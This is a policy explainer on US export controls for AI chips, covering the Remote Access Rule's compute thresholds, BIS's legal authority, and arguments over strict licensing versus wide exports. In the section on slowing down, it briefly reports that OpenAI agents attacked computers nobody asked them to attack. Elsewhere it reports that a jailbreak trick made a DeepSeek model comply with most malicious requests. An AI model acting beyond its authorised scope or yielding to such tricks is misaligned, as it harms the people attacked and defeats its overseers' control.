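Online retailers and social media companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempts computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for such "commercial recommender systems", reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A company relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

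The definition covers only systems designed and used solely to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. According to Greenberg Traurig, a system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Japan to choose which shoes to show customers, but would lose the exemption if it used the same system to write descriptions of the shoes.

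The chips are identical in both cases, and a tenant can switch them from recommending shoes to training a language model by loading different software. The exemption therefore works only if the data centre's owner knows what the tenant is running, not just who the tenant is.

### An operator in Johor

Suppose that a Malaysian company owns 5,000 H100s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and rents 700 of them to a Chinese firm. The rest go to customers with no Chinese connection. The Chinese firm's access comes to

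700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP,

which is below the threshold. The firm then asks for another hundred chips:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP.

The operator now needs a licence before it agrees, even though the chips were already in the building. It would not need one if it stopped at 757 chips. Providing the extra hundred from a second data centre in Singapore would not remove the requirement if the two sites share their workloads, because BIS would count their chips together. If the firm had already been renting 800 chips before the rule appeared, the operator would have to obtain a licence by 17 February to keep providing them.

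Crossing the threshold also affects the operator's suppliers. The control covers chips going to a data centre that provides this much access, not only those the Chinese tenant uses. A supplier that knows about the 800 would need a licence under this control to deliver ten more H100s to the data centre, even if they were for a Malaysian hospital. In Malaysia the supplier would need a licence anyway, under the separate rule for five countries. In Japan it ordinarily would not, but renting a Chinese tenant the last few dozen chips needed to cross the threshold could mean that all future chip deliveries to the building require a licence.

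BIS also applies a test based on the tenant's share of the data centre, which it says has been part of its rules since 2023. A small data centre can fail this test without coming near 12 million TPP:

| H100s rented to the Chinese firm | TPP | Share of the data centre | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 5,000 | 11.1 million | 14% | No | No |
| 800 of 5,000 | 12.7 million | 16% | Yes | No |
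| 600 of 1,000 | 9.5 million | 60% | No | Yes |

The operator in the last row would not breach the new control, but BIS would say that its chip supplier needed a licence if the supplier knew who the main user would be.

### Chips going to five countries

Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to sell them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It reviews applications case by case and takes into account how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

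An exporter can ship without a licence if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports to BIS every month. Each report must list everyone involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so officials learn where the chips went only after they have shipped.

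The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in these markets, since they can fill a data centre in Johor with chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence decision. But the exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. WilmerHale notes that the data-centre control has no exception for American operators, so an American company in Johor also needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese firm.

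The Malaysian competitor can also no longer choose to be vetted just once, because BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. That abolished the data-centre version of validated end user status, along with the national quotas and the controls on exporting model weights. The older licence requirement for about 40 other countries remains, and the United Arab Emirates has a separate exception for approved entities.

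BIS has tried to discourage other governments from helping companies evade the rule by listing possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. These include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. BIS has not committed to imposing any of these consequences or specified how much evasion would trigger them.

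### Chips designed for Chinese customers

The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own chips made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is controlled. Foundries could previously overcome that presumption by, for example, packaging the chip outside China and the other embargoed countries and verifying that it had few enough transistors. They can no longer do this for designers with a location or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, in any of the other countries on the older licensing lists, or in one of the five countries. BIS must generally have approved or authorised these designers.

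The change also affects companies with no link to China. Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing power looks more like a service. BIS itself took that view for many years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

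The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says that some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023. Its rule that year applied to chips sent to any country "for" a covered company. In the new rule's preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS argues that "for" was never limited to the companies that receive the chips. In its view, a shipment is also "for" a covered company that is the buyer behind the transaction, or that remotely uses more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that have violated this requirement to report themselves.

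This could be expensive for companies that thought they were complying. Suppose a supplier sold chips in 2024 to a Malaysian data centre it knew would serve a single Chinese tenant. Under BIS's current reading, the supplier needed a licence, although National Law Review observes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention providing computing power as a service. The supplier must now decide whether to report a sale it believed was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable".

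BIS's reading has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and the 2009 opinion was about whether a rental is an export, not whether someone may export chips to supply one. But BIS did not act as though it had already restricted these arrangements. In 2023 it was still asking cloud companies for their views on possible regulation, and in its May 2025 guidance on rentals it warned only about models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Singling out those uses would have been strange if every rental to a Chinese main user already required a licence.

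The new control raises a further difficulty because BIS applies it both to sales of chips and to later changes of customer. BIS's legal authority is well established when a supplier ships chips to Johor knowing that a Chinese firm will use 800 of them, because goods cross a border and officials have long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. When an operator already has the chips and accepts a new tenant, it provides only a service, which BIS has to call a transfer to bring it under the statute. WilmerHale regards regulating foreign companies' computing services as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority.

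The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. Congress has described the bill as expanding BIS's statutory power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services, and BIS urged Congress to pass it. The bill has attracted some support from both parties but has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

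A company challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS asked for this power because it did not have it. This argument is good but not decisive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, and bills fail for many reasons unrelated to their merits. Passing the bill would give future restrictions on rentals a much stronger legal basis. It would probably not settle whether a rental in 2024 was illegal, since that depends on what the older law and regulations meant at the time.

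Operators may comply anyway, because even an operator that wins in court needs new chips every few years, and BIS has considerable influence over whether it gets them.

### Data centres inside the United States

The Remote Access Rule does not cover chips in American data centres. Installing a chip in Virginia is not an export, because the chip stays in the country, and it is not an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a transfer within a *foreign* country. National Law Review concludes that the rule, by its terms, does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese firm could therefore rent 5,000 B300s in Virginia without a licence under this rule, while a supplier would need a licence to send chips to a data centre in Japan that rented the firm 223 B300s.

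The gap is less serious than it looks from those numbers, because American officials can demand records from a company in Virginia, or order it to cut off a customer, more easily than they can with a company in Johor. But officials first need to know that the customer exists. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

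BIS cannot bring these data centres under the Remote Access Rule by lowering the threshold or adding countries, because the rule would still apply only where there is an export or a foreign transfer. The 2024 proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers instead. The Remote Access Security Act might provide another basis, since Congress's description of the bill refers to remote access through cloud services without limiting it to chips abroad.

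## The case for strict licensing

Supporters of strict licensing want to keep Chinese companies from owning or renting advanced American AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the Remote Access Rule and said the best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). David Feith, who worked for both Trump administrations, told senators that compute is China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race" (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, also argues for keeping the controls. The most detailed estimates come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

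Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also argues for strict controls, and it has a financial interest in them. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese developers threaten its market share by selling cheaper models. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slowed its Chinese rivals would help its business even if they did nothing for security, so its factual claims need checking against other evidence.

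The argument has five premises:

1. Developers with more compute can build better AI models and run them for more users.
2. Chinese companies cannot make enough AI chips for their own needs, and will not be able to for several years.
3. An American chip that a Chinese company buys or rents therefore adds to Chinese computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.
4. Withholding these chips preserves an American lead in AI.
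5. That lead makes the United States and its allies safer.

The first four are empirical, though the fourth is partly a forecast. The fifth combines a forecast about what advanced AI will be able to do with a political judgement about which governments should have it first.

### Compute and Chinese supply

Anthropic bases the first premise on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, their training data and the computing power used to train them. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which supported the AI Diffusion Rule, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers also need compute to serve customers and test new ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, responds to people who expect better algorithms to make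 up for a shortage of chips. It argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so whoever has more chips should find more of them.

Anthropic's 2025 comment also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI as a sign that export controls have slowed Chinese developers. From late 2021, American developers increased the compute they used for training about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of (5/3)³ ≈ 4.6 in three years. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

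The second premise has better support. IFP expected Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Feith cites McGuire's estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of a chip shortage. They know their own supplies, though a company that is behind has a reason to blame foreign restrictions.

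IFP defends the third premise by arguing that Huawei would sell every chip it could make even if Nvidia were competing for the same customers. The Chinese government steers buyers towards domestic chips, and demand far exceeds what Huawei can supply. Any American chips would therefore add to Huawei's sales rather than replace them. IFP also expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s if Washington allowed it, but they have not yet done so. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers and none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Feith concedes that resistance in Beijing may be part of the reason. An American refusal to sell makes no difference to chips that the Chinese government would keep out anyway.

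The premise is stronger for rented chips, which Chinese companies have been eager to use. Feith argues that China gets most of the strategic benefit wherever the chips are, even in Ashburn, Virginia, where the Remote Access Rule does not apply.

### How large the American advantage would be

IFP has tried to work out how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026 under different export policies. Its first report, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), dealt with the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. IFP assumed that American firms would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese firms 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and buyers in partner countries the rest. With no exports and no smuggling,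 the American advantage is

0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31.

If smugglers take 4 per cent of the American chips to China, and manufacturers cannot make more to replace them, it becomes

0.75 × 6,614,400 ÷ (167,000 + 275,600) ≈ 11.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200 with a slightly different measure of computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise than the 8-bit calculations most developers used at the time. IFP therefore gave a range for the American advantage, and the upper end applies if developers switch to 4-bit calculations.

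| Report | What reaches China in 2026 | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No exports, no smuggling | 31 times |
| October 2025 | 4% of American chips, smuggled | 11 to 12 times |
| October 2025 | B30As, conservative scenario | 4 times or less |
| October 2025 | B30As and similar chips from all American firms, most aggressive scenario | None: China leads by 1.1 times |
| December 2025 | No exports, no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
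| December 2025 | H200s without any limit on quantity | 1.2 to 6.7 times |

IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on B30As but get only 70 per cent of the computing power. It also assumed that they would receive up to $15 billion in government subsidies and keep smuggling some Blackwells. The lowest figure is 1.2 in IFP's summary and 1.3 in its main text.

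These ratios are very sensitive to their inputs because Chinese production is so small. Smuggling 4 per cent of the American chips takes few chips from American buyers but removes almost two-thirds of the advantage. If Chinese firms made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the ratio of 31 would fall to about 15. The ratios also cover only one year's new chips and leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five times in October 2025.

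The last row assumes unlimited exports, which no government has proposed. The January 2026 policy caps Chinese purchases of each product at half of American purchases. A more realistic test uses the 880,000 chips that officials had approved by May. If all of them were H200s, they would equal about 258,000 B300s in TPP. Adding these to Chinese production in IFP's October calculation reduces the advantage from 31 times to about 12 times, even if American buyers get no fewer chips. Approvals on that scale would have had about the same effect as the smuggling in IFP's scenario.

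America's large advantage in chips has not so far produced a large lead in models. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead. It attributes the small gap to chip smuggling, chip rentals abroad and "distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if Washington stopped all three. But chip licensing would limit distillation only to the extent that distillation needs compute, so licensing alone would probably add less to the lead. The small gap could also mean that compute matters less than the first premise assumes.

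### Why the lead would matter

Anthropic's main fear is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do much of that work. Its second concern is military. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities.

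A lead of a year or two helps in such a case because it gives defenders time to fix their software. It helps less against repression within China, where the government can use a model a year behind the best. Anthropic also worries about weak safeguards on Chinese models. When US government testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Denying chips to DeepSeek would delay its next model but would not give the company a reason to make it safer.

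Export controls can only delay China, so their value also depends on when advanced AI arrives. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years. If that period comes later, Chinese factories may have caught up, and the controls will have delayed China when the delay mattered less.

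### American buyers first

A separate argument for restricting exports would apply even if China were no threat. Advanced chips draw on the same supply of memory, factory capacity and packaging, so a chip for a Chinese customer can mean one fewer for an American customer. In IFP's conservative B30A scenario, if manufacturers could not expand production, China would account for 16 per cent of American AI chip revenue and other customers would lose roughly a sixth of their supply. Those customers would lose little or nothing if manufacturers could expand.

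Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, turned this argument into the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Supporters quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) called this "serve American buyers first". Microsoft publicly backed the bill. Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that it also supported the bill, according to a press report that Business Recorder relays. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* lists Anthropic as another supporter and reports that the bill would have given Amazon and Microsoft priority access to chips, which gave those two companies an unusually direct commercial interest in it.

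CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill would also have restricted older chips that pose no threat to national security. This is a good objection if the purpose is security, but a weaker one if the purpose is to relieve a shortage, because making even a weak chip for China uses memory and factory capacity.

The Senate passed the bill in 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill, but the House version omitted it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. A month later, BIS gave American orders priority in its own conditions for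 selling H200s to China.

Banks has since proposed a ban in place of the queue. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions against remote access. On 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader who had to approve the act's inclusion in the new defence bill did so, according to Maggie Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass that bill.

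### Room to slow down

Some supporters of strict licensing want a larger lead so that American companies can develop AI more slowly without being overtaken. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that the United States could not slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he had decided that it must slow down, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

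Chip controls matter because a country's lead limits how long it can delay AI development for safety work. If American developers are 12 months ahead, they can spend up to 12 months on extra safety work before a Chinese developer that does not slow down overtakes them. Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips and acting against smuggling and distillation.

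Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, doubts that any lead will ever seem large enough. Qian asked people in Washington who favoured stricter controls how far ahead the United States needed to be, and none had a clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up. When the models gave no cause for alarm, people pointed to Chinese engineers, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

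Qian thus accepts that a lack of chips holds China back, and questions only whether Americans would use the resulting lead to slow down. Anthropic's own writing gives some support for this doubt. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which it probably wouldn't be if American developers were using it to slow down.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, uses a mathematical model of a race between two countries to raise a different problem. In one version, the leader pauses while the other country sprints to catch up. According to the article, this ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply is cut. Chip controls might still give the leader more time, but they would not persuade China to slow down too.

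Amodei's later proposals partly answer Qian. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits on self-improving AI, alongside safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". If Congress passed such limits now, American companies would have to slow down with the lead they already have.

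## The case for exporting quickly and widely

Opponents of strict licensing also want the United States to lead in AI, but they judge the lead by how much of the world runs on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the country would be best served if AI development everywhere continued to rely on American technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has also measured winning by worldwide market share. President Trump defends selling all but the most advanced chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes him as saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing."

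Most of these people have a financial interest in exports. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang has personally lobbied Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Oracle, which rents out computing power, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, both opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that it would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Even the government would profit from H200 sales, through the 25 per cent fee that Trump announced. When questioned about smuggling, Huang conceded to the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

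Supporters of wide exports make several independent arguments. They argue that countries that build on American chips will keep needing American software and suppliers, and that buyers Washington refuses will turn to Huawei. They also think that denying chips to China speeds up the growth of its own chip industry, and that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.

### Customers who keep coming back

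Programs for Nvidia's chips generally rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A Brazilian company whose engineers have spent two years tuning their programs for CUDA would have to redo much of that work to move to Huawei's chips, so it will probably buy from Nvidia again. It will also want repairs, updates and the next generation of chips. Washington can withhold these, which gives it some influence over the company and its government.

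DeepSeek's experience suggests that switching is hard. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

But China is also the best evidence that customers can leave. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese chips had taken 41 per cent by 2025. Most Chinese developers must have been using CUDA when that shift began. Chan adds that Huawei's latest chip is more compatible with CUDA, which makes switching easier. Chinese companies had unusual reasons to switch, because Washington had cut off their supply and Beijing wanted them to buy domestic chips. A Brazilian company that can buy what it likes has much less reason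 to switch. This kind of influence probably lasts longest if Washington rarely uses it.

Data centres that use American chips do not necessarily run American AI models. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) point out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models to users around the world. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps its customers run Chinese models, and it makes money whichever model they choose.

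Despite Bresnick's observation, the argument from dependence still holds for hardware. A government that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips still needs Nvidia, even if every chip runs DeepSeek. But the Trump administration wants more than dependence on American hardware. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, hopes to see the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Values depend far more on the model that answers a user's question than on the chip that runs it.

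The Remote Access Rule does little about this, because a company in São Paulo can download a DeepSeek model and run it for Brazilian customers without giving DeepSeek access to the chips. Withholding chips from Brazil would be a poor remedy, because American developers need data centres there too. Price seems to matter more. Chan notes that anyone can download many of the best Chinese models for free, whereas most of the best American ones are closed and cost money.

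### The American AI Exports programme

The Trump administration has tried to solve this problem by promoting chips and models together. A July 2025 executive order, quoted by CyberScoop, aimed to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports programme that October. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the programme also aims to make countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

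Companies apply in consortia, and each consortium must offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The Commerce Department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value originates in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Applicants must also name a target market and their foreign competitors there. They have a stronger case if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

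The department had received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The department named the first 33 successful consortia on 16 November, the day it announced the Remote Access Rule. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the consortia get faster licence reviews and referrals for federal financing. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without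 offering the full package.

So far, the department has mostly approved offers rather than sales. A selected consortium gets government support but still has to find a customer and, where the rules require one, get an export licence. Some packages may lead to few chip exports. Salesforce's consists largely of business software and AI agents that run on its own cloud. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a more concrete step, a November agreement with the Qatari government to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

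*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the programme could become a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". It is sensible to judge the programme by whether it produces deals that would not otherwise happen, because a sale to a customer who would have bought Nvidia chips regardless helps Nvidia but does not keep anyone away from Huawei. The programme's strategic value therefore depends on how many customers Huawei could supply.

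### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the gap in computing power is far wider. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent.

Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, it would be only 6 per cent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire deliberately overestimated Huawei's production, assuming two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power still came to only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Some figures are larger, such as DIGITIMES's projection that all Chinese makers together will have 13 per cent of the global market in 2026. Shares look larger when analysts count chips instead of computing power, since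 Huawei makes about one chip for every four of Nvidia's.

The main obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips on top of one another, and it sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production shows how little rests on Chinese-made HBM:

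| Huawei chip | Made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 197). Epoch expects Chinese factories to narrow the memory gap to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's newer chips should by then get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which leaves an overall gap of about 100 times.

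ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027. Huawei aims to double performance with each generation. The current 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, so the 960DT should roughly match the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory, and Epoch and McGuire both expect Nvidia's lead per chip to widen in 2027.

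Huawei is more competitive on price. Epoch estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000 and assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000. The B300 gives 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often matters more for answering chatbot users than for training a model, so a foreign data centre might want Huawei's chips for answering users if it could get them.

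### Huawei's customers abroad

There is little sign that foreign data centres are getting Chinese AI chips in quantity. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would use Huawei's AI servers for a national project, then withdrew the remark. Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services in emerging markets, but those services do not have to run on Chinese chips. Bresnick writes that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas.

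American pressure may also have discouraged sales. BIS's May 2025 warning about Ascend chips gives foreign operators a reason to avoid them even if Huawei has some to spare. The low sales alone therefore don't show how many buyers would choose Huawei if they were free to.

Huawei could win over a small country without matching Nvidia. Five per cent of its 2026 output is 44,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 49,900 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India's ordinary licensed buyers over three years. Beijing could equip a few favoured governments if it were willing to leave Alibaba and Tencent shorter of chips. It could not do this for dozens of countries, or for one that wanted several hundred thousand chips.

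The worry about replacement is more plausible for 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's output that year, but it is more than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026 and enough to supply many foreign data centres. Advocates of wide exports can reasonably argue that the United States should win those customers before then. It is much less plausible that a few months' wait for a licence in 2026 would drive a large buyer to a supplier with so few chips to ship.

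### Would sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The reasoning is that Chinese companies have less need for Huawei's chips if they can get Nvidia's, and must help Huawei improve if they cannot.

Chan gives the historical case for this view. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but two rounds of American restrictions made self-sufficiency a priority across the supply chain. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the Biden administration added more controls in 2022 and 2023. Chan concludes that controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

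Export controls are most likely to help Huawei through software. Nvidia has improved its CUDA software partly by working with leading AI developers, who use its chips intensively and find the faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, because export controls move more of their work onto its chips. This process is at an early stage, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

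Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, so it hardly needed controls to make it want its own chips. This is persuasive about Beijing's intentions but less so about speed, since a Chinese developer with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Feith is more convincing in arguing that China lags in AI chips because it lacks the tools and know-how to make them, and the memory shortage fits that explanation. Washington could sell China finished chips and still keep the controls that limit Huawei's output most directly, those on memory and chipmaking machines.

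Lutnick's plan also needs Beijing's cooperation. China requires import licences for Nvidia's chips and has been slow to grant them. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* suggests this may be partly to leave room for domestic makers. Feith thinks some officials want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips.

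No H200s had reached China by the spring, but the restrictions have since loosened somewhat. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of H100- and H200-generation chips to China in the quarter it reported in November. However, Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from selling AI chips to Chinese data centres, so the company presumably did not expect China to open up.

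Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with the orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That supports IFP's view that Nvidia's sales would take few orders from Huawei. If the 880,000 chips that American officials had approved by May were all H200s, they would supply as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing can let some of them in while Huawei can't meet demand, then stop the imports once Huawei can. American sales would then give Chinese developers more computing power now and do little to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

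### Paying for research

Chip companies must spend a great deal designing each new generation of chips before they can sell any, so a company with more sales can afford more research. Nvidia's supporters argue that export controls shrink its market and leave those sales to Huawei, which can then spend the revenue on catching up.

Nvidia's accounts give little support to the first half of this argument, because its research does not appear to be short of money. In the quarter it reported in November, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110 per cent more than a year earlier, and the shipments to China made up about 2 per cent of that. Morgan Stanley expects the whole Chinese AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030. If Nvidia won all of it, the extra revenue would be large, but only about 16 per cent of its current annualised data-centre revenue.

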